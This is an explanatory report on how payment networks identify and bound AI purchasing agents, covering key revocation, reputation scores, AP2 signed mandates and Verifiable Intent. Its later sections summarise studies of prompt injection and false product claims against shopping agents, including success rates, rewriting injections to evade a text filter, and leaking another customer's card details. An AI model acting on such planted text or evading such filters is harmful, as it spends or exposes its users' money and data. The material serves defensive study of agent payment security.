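Each payment network currently has its own way of checking which agent is acting and who answers for it. On September 10, Ant International (2026), the company behind the payment service Alipay+, announced that it had begun work with Mastercard and Visa on a shared framework. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that the companies plan to link every agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, agree on certification requirements and monitor transactions continuously. The work covers payments in Singapore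 and runs through a platform convened by the country's central bank, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*.

The shared framework would save developers from proving the same facts to each network. It wouldn't guarantee them admission, because each network would still do its own verification and make its own decisions. The framework is also only a start. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) said in June that the infrastructure to verify agents did not yet exist at scale. That is probably still true for a supplier that receives an order from an unknown company's agent.

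### Cancelling a stolen key

Suppose a thief copies the firm's private key and starts placing orders from another computer. The firm notices and removes the matching public key from its directory. Suppliers that saved a copy of the public key will still accept the thief's signatures until they next check the directory.

Meunier and Major state that their draft protocol has no way to revoke a key. An agent's owner cannot use it to warn suppliers that a key has been stolen, so how soon suppliers stop accepting the key depends on how long they keep their copies of it. The draft's sample directory allows 24 hours. Meunier and Major call short-lived signatures the only faster remedy. These help against a thief who has copied a signed request, but a thief who has the key can sign new ones.

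The table shows the worst case, in which suppliers refreshed their copies just before the firm removed the key. It assumes the thief orders at the agent's usual pace of one order every 17 seconds and spends $200 each time.

| Suppliers refresh the key every | Lookups per supplier per day | Orders after removal | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 208 | about $42,000 |
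| 5 minutes | 288 | 17 | about $3,400 |
| 1 second | 86,400 | 1 at most | $200 |

The firm's daily limit of $250,000 doesn't help if only the firm's own software enforces it, because the thief's orders never pass through that software. A payment provider that handles all the orders could still stop them at the limit. Losses also start before the period counted in the table's first row, because the firm needs time to notice the theft.

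More frequent lookups make suppliers more dependent on the directory. If it goes offline, they must choose between refusing honest agents and trusting old copies of their keys. Meunier and Major say that a failed lookup must not erase a stored key. Otherwise, one company's outage would cancel its keys everywhere. Under this rule, though, a stolen key can also remain in use during an outage.

Short-lived credentials avoid most of the lookups. The firm could give its agent a new credential every five minutes, so a stolen one would soon expire. But the firm's server must issue 288 credentials a day without fail. If a thief has taken over the agent's computer instead of copying one credential, the server will keep issuing new ones until the firm cuts that computer off.

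### Reputation and cheap identities

A supplier could also judge an unknown agent by its past behavior. Ant International already has a proprietary Agent Trust Rating, which controls how much autonomy an agent gets, according to FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol*. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) is one author's detailed proposal for how such a system might work, not an agreed standard.

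Sharif's score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to five measures: whether the agent's code matches its declared specification, how many of its transactions succeeded, how consistently it behaves, how long it has been active, and how few anomalies it has caused. An agent that scores between 20 and 39 may spend up to $10 at a time and $50 a day, while one that scores 80 or more may spend up to $50,000 at a time and $200,000 a day. The stockroom agent would need the top level, and even that daily limit would be too low on busy days.

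New identities cost almost nothing, which weakens the score. Sharif calculates that an attacker with 100 agents at the $50 level could spend $5,000 a day, and therefore proposes capping the total for all of one developer's agents. But the cap works only if the attacker can't open 100 developer accounts, so the score still depends on proof of who is behind each agent, which it was supposed to supplement.

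A patient attacker can also build a good reputation. Each successful transaction adds half a point, up to 30 points, so 60 purchases of $1 earn the full bonus. Waiting periods between levels slow the attacker down, but Sharif acknowledges that someone could reach the top level in a little over 60 days and then commit a large fraud.

Stealing a trusted agent's key is quicker. Sharif's system raises an alarm if a purchase exceeds five times the agent's average, if the agent makes more than ten purchases in a minute, or if three purchases in an hour come close to its limit for a single purchase. The thief in the stockroom example triggers none of these alarms, because a $200 order is exactly five times the usual $40, the thief places only three or four orders a minute, and $200 is far below the top level's $50,000 limit. Sharif also requires the system to cancel an agent within one second of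 the developer's request, which would limit the damage once the firm noticed. If the scoring service is offline, however, merchants are supposed to rely on stored scores for agents they know.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would keep such histories in public registries that no single company controls. One holds agents' identities, another holds feedback from their clients, and a third holds the results of outside checks. A supplier could look up an agent there without joining a card network. But anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent and also create clients to praise it. An agent with bad reviews can return under a new identity. Suppliers can protect themselves by giving newcomers very low limits, although this also holds back honest newcomers.

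### When copies share a key

All of these systems rely on keys, which don't always correspond to individual agents. Under Web Bot Auth, the company that provides an agent normally owns the signing key. A signature from a large provider may therefore identify the company whose product made a request, but not the customer who sent it. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. Visa's protocol provides information about the customer separately.

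If the firm runs ten copies of its purchasing agent with one key, the supplier sees a single customer, which is fine for billing. But if one copy starts ordering the wrong gloves, the signatures won't show which one, and cancelling the key stops all ten. And if each copy counts only its own spending against the $250,000 daily limit, the firm could spend $2.5 million in a day.

Separate keys fix this. Meunier and Major recommend a different key and directory for each agent that a developer wants to tell apart. For software inside an organization, Salowey and Sheffer are drafting a standard in which a signed token ties a key to a particular running program. The firm could then stop one copy while the others kept working, as long as it added up their spending in one place.

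In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask what the law should count as one agent. They imagine an AI model that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to improve a home internet connection. Months later, federal investigators ask who used a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the one that approved the change.

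Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which separates agents into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity is enough for most purchases, because a supplier mainly needs to know who will pay. Thick identity matters more for reputation, because a firm could replace the AI model in its agent but keep the same key, and the new model would inherit the score the old one had earned.

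One proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It would own property and sign every official action with its own digital certificate, traceable to its owners. Proponents expect the agents in charge to share the certificate only with agents that have the same goals, because they could lose the money and computing power they need if they choose badly. The proposal would need new law, and it assumes that agents can judge one another's goals well. Putting the owner's name on the certificate is the easier part, and a supplier could use it before anyone knows whether the rest works.

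### A known agent can still misbehave

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that checking the signature ensures that a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The signature is evidence that the parts of the request it covers are authentic and unaltered, but whether the source is trustworthy depends on how well Visa vetted the agent. Meunier and Major, by contrast, say that a valid signature in their protocol doesn't show who operates an agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

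Vetting can exclude a known fraudster, but the people who vet an agent can't foresee every page it will read. If a seller hides an instruction in a product description and the agent follows it, the agent signs the resulting order with its real key. It does the same if it innocently misreads a catalogue. When the firm's agent orders gloves in the wrong size, all seven of Cloudflare's checks pass, and the supplier can identify the firm to bill.

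## Signed mandates that state what an agent may buy

The supplier knows whom to bill for the gloves, but not whether the firm allowed its agent to buy them. The agent can show that it has permission by presenting a mandate, a signed statement of what it may buy or pay. The supplier's software checks the order against the mandate before accepting the order.

Google introduced one system of such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The first version dealt mainly with purchases that a person approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while nobody is present, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol.

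### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

- The *shopping agent* finds products, fills a cart and carries out the purchase. Here it is the firm's purchasing agent.
- The *trusted surface* is a screen, for example in a wallet app, that shows the firm's buyer what the agent wants to do and creates a signed mandate if the buyer agrees.
- The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds the firm's payment details and releases a payment token for a purchase.
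- The *merchant* is the glove supplier.
- The *merchant payment processor* handles the payment for the supplier.

One company can play several of these roles. A language model can handle the communication in any role except the trusted surface. But deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, has to do the verification in every role.

A conventional program checks the mandates, rather than a model, because models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. A sentence in a product description, for example, might cause a model to accept a bad mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot yet prevent this, so the design treats every model as a potential attacker, including the firm's own shopping agent. A program that compares two numbers can have bugs, but it does not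 follow instructions hidden in text.

### Two mandates, open and closed

Every AP2 purchase needs a checkout mandate for the supplier and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Either mandate can be open, setting limits in advance, or closed, approving one specific purchase.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Sellers and items the agent may choose | One exact cart |
| Payment mandate | Limits such as a maximum amount, allowed payees and allowed cards | One exact payment for that cart |

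If the firm's buyer is present, only the closed forms are necessary:

1. The agent fills a cart on the supplier's system. The supplier signs the final cart, including the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. It puts a hash of the signed cart in both.
3. The trusted surface shows the buyer the cart and the payment. The buyer approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
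4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the supplier, which confirms that the hash matches the latest version of the cart.
6. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment.
7. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

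The hash ties both mandates to a single purchase. If someone changes the order from 40 boxes to 400 after the buyer approves it, the new cart has a different hash and the supplier's check fails. Web Bot Auth makes this protection optional, but AP2 requires it. A thief also cannot attach a stolen payment mandate to a different cart, because the processor compares the hashes.

The hash also lets the payment companies confirm that they are paying for the right cart without seeing what is in it. Because a supplier sells a limited number of products, a payment company could still try to guess the contents by hashing likely orders and comparing the results with the cart's hash. AP2 therefore requires randomness in the signed cart, so that two identical orders produce different hashes.

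### Buying while nobody is present

For purchases without a person present, the buyer approves two open mandates in advance, both of which contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it writes the closed mandates, signs them with its private key and sends them with the open ones. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the open mandate it depends on.

The supplier can then check the firm's signature, which covers the limits and the agent's public key. It uses that key to verify the agent's signature on the closed mandate, which contains the hash of the supplier's cart. Someone who copies an open mandate from a log file cannot use it without the agent's private key.

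The same rule makes it hard for agents to share work. If the purchasing agent passed the job to a second agent that specializes in safety equipment, the second agent's signature would not match the key in the mandate. If the first agent handed over its private key instead, nobody could tell afterwards which agent had bought the gloves. AP2's designers think the protocol could support delegation between shopping agents, but they left it out of the v0.2 specification.

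The supplier also needs a reason to trust the signature on the open mandate. In one arrangement, the buyer approves the mandate with a digital credential from a bank or another issuer that the supplier trusts. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the buyer the mandate and signs it on the buyer's behalf. The second is simpler to set up, but each supplier must decide which agent companies to trust, and those companies must keep the signing key away from their models.

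### Testing two orders

Suppose the stockroom is short of medium gloves, and the buyer approves a pair of open mandates. In words, they state:

- *Sellers:* Supplier A or Supplier B.
- *Items:* exactly five boxes of medium gloves, under either supplier's product code.
- *Payment:* no more than $200, from the company card, to one of those two suppliers.
- *Agent:* only the agent whose public key appears here.
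- *Expiry:* one hour after signing.

The checkout mandate lists the sellers and items, and the payment mandate contains the payment terms. Both include the agent's key and the expiry time. This is close to the sample in AP2's documentation, in which an agent has an hour to buy a pair of sneakers from one shop for up to $200 and finds them for $199.

Twenty minutes later, Supplier A offers the gloves at $38 a box, and the agent signs an order for $190. The last column of the table shows the result if the price had risen to $42 a box and the agent had signed for $210.

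| Check | Who makes it | Order for $190 | Order for $210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent's signature match the key in the open payment mandate, and is the mandate still valid? | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| Is Supplier A an allowed payee? | Credential provider | Pass | Pass |
| Is the amount $200 or less? | Credential provider | Pass | **Fail** |
| Are the signature and expiry of the checkout mandate valid? | Supplier A | Pass | Not reached |
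| Does the hash match the cart that Supplier A signed? | Supplier A | Pass | Not reached |
| Are the seller, product code and quantity allowed? | Supplier A | Pass | Not reached |
| Does the payment token belong to this cart? | Payment processor | Pass | Not reached |

The credential provider refuses to issue a token for the $210 order and sends the agent a signed receipt with the error. Supplier A would have found nothing wrong with that order, because its part of the mandate contains no price limit.

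The credential provider would approve an order for five boxes of large gloves at $190, because the amount and the payee are fine and it cannot see the size. Supplier A would then have to refuse the order, because the product code is not in the mandate. A mandate with an item list can therefore catch an order for the wrong size, which the firm's two spending limits could not. The list doesn't help if the wrong code was already in the mandate when the buyer approved it, perhaps because a deceptive web page misled the agent.

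Only the supplier checks the item list, and it earns money if it accepts the order, so a dishonest supplier could skip the check. The firm would then have to notice the wrong gloves and complain.

Software that doesn't recognize a limit must treat that limit as failed. A supplier or credential provider that cannot evaluate a limit can also return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the exact cart.

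Everyone who handles a mandate must also read its amounts in the same unit. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, and its sample mandate correctly gives 20000 for $200. But another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the buyer approved.

### What each company learns

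A buyer may not want Supplier A to know that Supplier B is also on the list. AP2 handles this with selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal only parts of a signed mandate.

Before signing, the software adds a random string to each entry it may need to hide and computes a hash of the two together. The signed mandate contains only these hashes. When the agent buys from Supplier A, it sends the mandate along with Supplier A's entry and its random string. Supplier A hashes the entry and string together, finds the result in the signed mandate and knows the firm approved it. Supplier A sees only a hash of Supplier B's entry. If the software hashed entries without random strings, Supplier A could hash its competitors' names and look for a match. The software may also add decoy hashes so Supplier A cannot count how many other sellers the firm approved.

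The agent must reveal to each company only what that company needs for its check. The credential provider learns the amount and the payee but not the size of the gloves. Supplier A learns which gloves the firm will accept but not that the firm would pay up to $200 for them, because Supplier A could use that figure when quoting a price. If Supplier A processes its own payments, however, it also receives the payment mandate and may learn the maximum from it.

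### Using a mandate twice

A valid mandate can still do harm if someone uses it more than once. The agent might resend a closed mandate because the first attempt timed out, or an attacker might copy it from a log. An agent could also sign two different closed mandates under one open mandate, buying five boxes from Supplier A and five more from Supplier B.

Expiry limits how long any of this can continue. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, though even an hour leaves plenty of time for a second order. A short expiry also matters if the buyer changes their mind, because v0.2 relies on the agent's own software to manage active mandates and leaves other ways of managing them outside the specification.

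AP2's main rule against double purchases is that a shopping agent must not present an open mandate again until it receives a signed rejection of the previous attempt. The agent can try Supplier B if Supplier A rejects the order, but must stop if Supplier A accepts it. If Supplier A's server crashes and returns nothing, an agent that follows the rule strictly cannot try again and must ask the buyer for a new mandate.

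The agent has to enforce this rule on itself, even though AP2 treats the agent's model as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests having the model request a signature from deterministic code, which checks the closed mandate before signing it. The same code could check the receipts and refuse to sign while an earlier order is still open. AP2 requires developers to keep the model from tampering with those receipts.

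The companies on the other side may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. Neither supplier can see the other's order. If the agent uses the same credential provider for both orders, that provider sees both payment mandates and could stop the second, provided it keeps a record.

An open payment mandate can allow several payments for repeat purchases, up to a maximum number and a total budget, and the companies that check it must keep a running total. But the items in each cart must match the item list exactly, so the agent cannot split one list across several orders. This kind of mandate therefore suits a standing order for the same five boxes every month better than a stockroom that places 5,000 different orders a day.

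The firm can either drop the item list and limit the agent only to approved sellers and a budget, which would allow the large gloves again, or sign separate mandates for each order. The buyer wouldn't have to approve them one at a time, because AP2 allows a single approval to cover many mandates. A buyer who has just worked on the stock list for an hour could approve the next day's orders together, although those mandates would need to last a day instead of an hour.

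### The cost of stopping replays

Four researchers at eBay designed a program called the Zero-Trust Runtime Verifier (ZTRV) to catch repeated mandates on the receiving side. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, describe how it handles each request before the supplier or payment company acts on it:

1. It checks the signature and rejects the mandate if it is too old.
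2. It computes a hash of the circumstances, including which agent is buying, from whom and for what task, and compares this with a hash in the mandate. A mandate for Supplier A therefore fails at Supplier B.
3. It looks up the mandate's one-time number in a list of used numbers. If the number is new, ZTRV records it in the same step, so two copies that arrive together cannot both pass.

The whole check, including the signature, took an average of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so the protection against replays adds less than that. At this speed, checking all 5,000 of the firm's daily orders would take a total of 19 seconds. ZTRV can also delete a number from its list once the mandate is too old to pass the first step. With one-hour mandates, the list would hold about 208 of the firm's orders at a time.

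ZTRV blocked every attack in the simulation and raised no false alarms, while a program that checked only signatures and expiry blocked none. The perfect score is limited evidence because Lan and colleagues tested the kinds of attack that the two extra checks target, used simulated agents and a mock supplier, and assumed that nobody had broken into the verifier. The speed result is more useful because it shows that a supplier would save little time by skipping the extra checks.

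ZTRV marks the number as used before it passes the order to the supplier. If the supplier's system then fails, an honest agent's second attempt with the same mandate looks like an attack.

The eBay paper appeared in February, two months before v0.2, so it describes weaknesses in the first version. Version 0.2 added several defenses, including the rule about rejections. But a list of used numbers is still worthwhile, because v0.2 lets payment companies decide whether to reject overlapping mandates.

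### Evidence in a dispute

Suppose Supplier A sends 50 boxes instead of five and charges the firm for all of them. The firm complains to its card issuer, and Supplier A replies that the agent ordered 50.

The issuer can settle this with the two closed mandates, the open mandates behind them and the two receipts. It recomputes the hash of the signed cart and confirms that both closed mandates contain it. It repeats the checks on signatures and limits that the companies should have made at the time of purchase. Then it confirms that each receipt contains the hash of its corresponding mandate. If everything matches, the issuer has a cart signed by Supplier A for five boxes at $38, and the firm cannot deny that its agent agreed to pay $190.

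None of this shows how many boxes were in the parcel. It also doesn't determine who bears the loss, because AP2 supplies evidence but leaves liability to the payment networks.

The issuer may also have trouble collecting the documents. Supplier A should have the checkout mandate and receipt, while the payment companies should have the payment mandate and receipt. Only the shopping agent could have all of them. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them, and it has no automatic way to request a missing one. Whoever keeps them must store the exact original text, because the hash changes if a program alters even the spacing.

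The evidence is weakest when the buying firm's complaint is about the agent. If the agent's provider signed the open mandate on the firm's behalf and the firm says it never saw the mandate, the provider's own signature is the only proof that the firm agreed. A credential from the firm's bank avoids this problem because a separate company vouches for the approval.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

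On March 5, 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a related system it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions, and what the agent and the merchant then did. Like AP2, it uses selective disclosure, so each company sees only the information it needs.

Verifiable Intent has much in common with AP2. It also separates limits on what the agent may buy from limits on how it may pay, according to a draft that an individual posted with the IETF. The two systems differ more clearly in where the chain of signatures starts. According to a summary on the Legal Context Protocol website, the first layer of Verifiable Intent is a credential from the card issuer, valid for about a year, that ties the consumer to a card. The consumer then signs the limits in a second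 layer. AP2 allows a credential like this but also accepts the agent company's signature, and it works with payment methods other than cards.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the systems as complementary, with AP2 standardizing how people define and communicate their consent and Verifiable Intent standardizing how companies represent and verify it as evidence. The division is less clear in practice, because v0.2 of AP2 also specifies a format for signed consent and the steps for verifying it in a dispute. A supplier that supports both may end up with two overlapping sets of checks.

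Verifiable Intent is also at an early stage. Its project page, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, labels the specification a draft, version 0.1. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay in the months after the announcement.

### Toward a common standard

Google and Mastercard have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement to April 28. One FIDO group is working on how people can let agents sign in and act for them without sharing their passwords. Its chairs at launch came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, according to the FIDO Alliance. The other group deals with payments, and its chairs came from Mastercard and Visa. Visa has its own protocol for agents, so its participation makes a standard that works across card networks more likely.

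FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further, with no commitment to adopt either one unchanged. FIDO does not appear to have published a finished specification yet, so a supplier that builds for v0.2 today may have to change its software.

The card industry is working on how to enforce limits on total spending, which a signed mandate handles badly because it doesn't record what an agent has already spent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. The agent's fourth purchase of the month could exceed the limit even though the credential is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. Somebody has to keep a running total, which becomes harder when several agents share a budget.

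EMVCo (2026), the body that manages the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework on September 1 for a shared service that would let the companies in a card payment register what a consumer authorized and look up how much of that authorization remained. EMVCo took comments until September 30, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) described the framework as still in development on October 2.

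There is little evidence so far of how mandates perform with real money. When Aviv and colleagues wanted to test the security of AP2 v0.2 for their August paper, they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own.

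## Valid signatures on purchases the user did not want

Suppose the stockroom needs one box of medium gloves. Supplier A sells a suitable box for $38 and a premium one for $95. In the premium gloves' description, the supplier falsely states that they have replaced the cheaper ones. The firm's agent believes this and orders the $95 box. The price is under $200 and the supplier is on the approved list, so unless the mandate also lists the allowed items, the order passes every check.

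The firm authorized this purchase but did not want it. Signatures protect a cart from later changes, but the agent reads the supplier's text and makes its choice before the cart is signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026), an early study of attacks on AP2, distinguishes the execution of a transaction from the reasoning behind it, and AP2 secures only the execution.

A fake shop can sign its carts as correctly as a real one. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store this Black Friday* (2026) reports that AI tools have already accidentally sent people to fake shops that scammers created with AI.

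### Instructions and false claims

A prompt injection contains a command to the agent, such as to add an item to the cart. Developers can train models to distrust such commands, because a product description should not contain any.

The false claim about the gloves contains no command. Suppliers do discontinue products, and an agent that ignored every such notice would keep trying to order gloves that are no longer sold. The agent therefore has to check whether the claim is true.

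*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) compared instructions with false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. Across 27 models from six organizations, false claims worked 72% of the time. The comparison between instructions and claims is only approximate because their scenarios differed.

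### Three attacks on AP2's sample agent

Louck and colleagues ran Google's sample code for AP2 v0.2 on their own computer, with fictional customers and cards. They tested the sample agent for purchases that a person confirms on the spot. They played a dishonest merchant that could write anything in its product descriptions but could not change the customer's request, the wallet or the model.

| Target | What the merchant's text did | Model | Trials | Success |
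|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% |
| Cart | Told the agent to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% |
| Choice of product | Gave the agent a false reason to prefer a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% |

The attack on payment details exposed a short description of the other customer's card, such as its brand and last four digits, but not the full number. Louck and colleagues reported the leak to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug.

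These rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than what an average dishonest merchant would. Louck and colleagues rewrote the attacks over three rounds, which raised the success rate from 32% to 90% for payment details and from 14% to 56% for carts. The models were also small and inexpensive, although the sample agents use this line of models by default. The attack on product choice worked less often against the older of the two models, at 23.3%.

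The problem also occurs outside AP2. On two unrelated agent systems, a false claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. Without the claim, the agents always chose the cheaper product.

### Which models resist

The attack on product choice succeeded against all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were not reliably safer. The attack succeeded 61.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test also included two models from other companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a rate of 41.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 1.2%. Opus 5 checked the product's availability with the merchant, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. In the separate test with 27 models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted on only 3.1% of the false claims.

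Developers can therefore build models that resist these attacks, but a buyer cannot identify a resistant model by its maker or price. In a test of the attack on payment details, one Google model leaked the details in 95% of trials and another leaked them in 5%.

Newer models show a similar spread. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of 80 payment tasks. On 26 tasks designed to trick the agent, GPT-6 Astra passed all of them and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Most of the recorded scams were repeat charges or prices above the list price, which software can catch by checking receipts and price lists. The results provide less evidence about false claims that a product has been replaced.

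How well a company's safeguards work can also depend on how the text reaches its assistant. Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when Louck and colleagues pasted in their most effective false claim, but it recommended the more expensive one in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. A shopping agent gets nearly all its product information from web pages.

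### Checking the cart instead of the text

Attackers could reword product descriptions to get past a filter that scans for suspicious wording. Louck and colleagues built such a filter, and AI models that could see its verdicts rewrote 79% of the cart attacks to get past it. The filter also wrongly blocked 12% of harmless texts in a difficult test set.

Their main defense, called A-VIP, therefore checks what the agent is about to do:

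1. *Find the right account.* The agent no longer chooses whose payment methods to look up. It sends a session number, and the credential provider identifies the customer from the login.
2. *Limit the payment token.* The credential provider returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, until it expires.
3. *Record the offer.* When the merchant shows its products, the agent's software saves each product's code, price and currency.
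4. *Compare the cart.* Every item must match a recorded product and price, the quantity must not exceed the customer's request, and the total must equal the sum of the lines. The payment must go to the merchant that showed the product. The software also rejects reused mandates and second carts under one approval.
5. *Question extra spending.* If the customer set no budget and the cart contains something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product, the software asks the customer to confirm it.

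The attack on payment details fails at the first step, however persuasive the text is, because the agent cannot name another customer. Altered carts fail at the fourth step, which caught all seven kinds that Louck and colleagues tested.

Neither check produced false alarms, because a legitimate cart matches the offer it came from. In real shops, carts may not match offers as closely. A-VIP accepts tax and shipping only if the merchant displayed them or the customer authorized them, so a shop that adds a surprise fee at checkout would trigger an alarm.

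The $95 gloves pass the fourth step because they are on sale for $95. Nothing in the cart is false, so comparing the cart with the offer cannot reveal the false claim behind the choice of gloves. The cart checks rejected none of the 68 successful attacks on product choice.

The fifth step flagged all 68 because the merchant always promoted a more expensive product. It also flagged all 16 honest purchases in which the customer wanted the more expensive product but had not stated a budget. A person has to tell the two groups apart, and the studies of human review suggest that many people would simply approve the purchases. The rule also misses false claims that promote the lowest-priced product, such as a cheap glove that tears.

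The software asked no questions in the eight honest purchases that had a budget. Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection, but that is true only of a tight budget. If the firm's budget is $200, the software has no reason to question the $95 gloves. Elsewhere, they have the customer confirm purchases made under a generous budget, which would bring the questions back.

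A-VIP takes about 20 milliseconds per transaction, or 100 seconds a day for all the firm's orders. It assumes that the shopping agent honestly records the merchant's offer. AP2 does not assume that agents are honest, so conventional code, not the model, should keep that record.

### Forty-eight threats to AP2

False product descriptions are only one way to interfere with a purchase. In their August analysis of AP2 v0.2, Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats and sorted them by what the attacker corrupts:

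- 10 change the meaning of a transaction, for example by misleading the agent before anyone signs.
- 9 make an action appear to come from the wrong person or company.
- 13 involve untrustworthy software or services.
- 9 involve reused or inconsistent transaction data.
- 7 leave too little evidence to determine who was responsible.

Aviv and colleagues scored each threat by averaging a standard severity score for software flaws with a score for how much an agent's autonomy, memory and tools could make the threat worse. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because they were assessing demonstrations rather than known attacks on real products. Misleading text that reaches the agent before signing scored 8.3 and 6.5 on the two measures, for a final score of 7.2, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0. Eight threats were high-risk in at least one of the five system designs studied.

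One of their demonstrations shows how an attacker can weaken the limits in a mandate. A customer asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The system includes a second agent that compares draft mandates with the customer's request, but an earlier software update has made it too lenient. The merchant claims in its terms that checkout may require up to $80, and its pricing tool leaves out the name of the payee. The shopping agent drafts a mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone. The second agent raises no objection, and the customer approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every later check passes.

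The customer could have seen the $80 on the approval screen, but the screen presented it as room for checkout costs. Aviv and colleagues propose that the screen show the exact maximum, state when there is no limit on payees, and reject any amount above the customer's original limit.

This attack needs several weaknesses at once, and Aviv and colleagues built the system that had them. Their testbed shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often real products have these flaws or whether a card network would stop the payment. The scores also don't account for defenses that companies may have added. The ratings seem fairly consistent, since eight outside raters reproduced the original severity level in 111 of 120 cases.

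### AP2's answer: limit the damage

AP2 relies on the limits in open mandates to contain the damage from prompt injection, which its designers don't expect to prevent. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, enforcing these limits keeps the worst outcome "strictly bounded" even if an agent chooses badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists defenses against prompt injection as unfinished work for AI developers.

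Louck and colleagues tested part of this argument by applying AP2's limits on payees and amounts to the results of successful attacks. The list of payees blocked all 634 attempts to redirect a payment. A maximum equal to the displayed price blocked all 534 inflated prices, but none of the 597 unwanted extra items, because adding them did not change the total. They did not apply AP2's list of allowed items, which should catch an extra item that appears on its own line.

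But these limits only help if someone sets them. The sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked sets none and relies on the customer to check the cart. Limits also cannot stop the attack on payment details, because the agent looks up those details before any mandate exists. As the camera example shows, limits offer little protection if the attacker influences the agent that drafts them.

### A vague and a precise mandate

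How much protection the limits give depends on how tightly the firm sets them. Suppose the right order is one box of medium gloves from Supplier A for $38, and Supplier B sells an equivalent box for $40. The firm could sign either of these mandates:

- *Vague:* spend up to $200 at Supplier A or Supplier B.
- *Precise:* buy one box of medium gloves, under either supplier's product code, for up to $40.

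| What happens | Order | Vague mandate | Precise mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the right gloves | $38 | Pass | Pass |
| A false claim leads it to the premium gloves | $95 | Pass | **Fail** |
| Hidden text makes it buy five boxes | $190 | Pass | **Fail** |
| Hidden text redirects the payment to a stranger | $38 | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| A false claim that Supplier A has sold out leads it to Supplier B | $40 | Pass | Pass |
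| Supplier A really raises its price | $42 | Pass | **Fail** |
| Both suppliers really replace the gloves with a new model | $39 | Pass | **Fail** |

Both mandates limit the damage, as AP2's designers say. Under the vague one, the firm could lose $200 on an order for something it can't use. If attackers misled the agent on every order, the firm could spend its whole daily limit of $250,000 on the wrong goods. The precise mandate ensures that the firm orders the right gloves and overpays by at most $2 per order, or $10,000 a day across 5,000 orders.

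If a firm's rules are too vague to rule out a bad purchase, software cannot flag it as a violation. In the loosest setting of *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment controls, an agent may pay anyone up to $50,000, so the test counts every payment within that limit as permitted.

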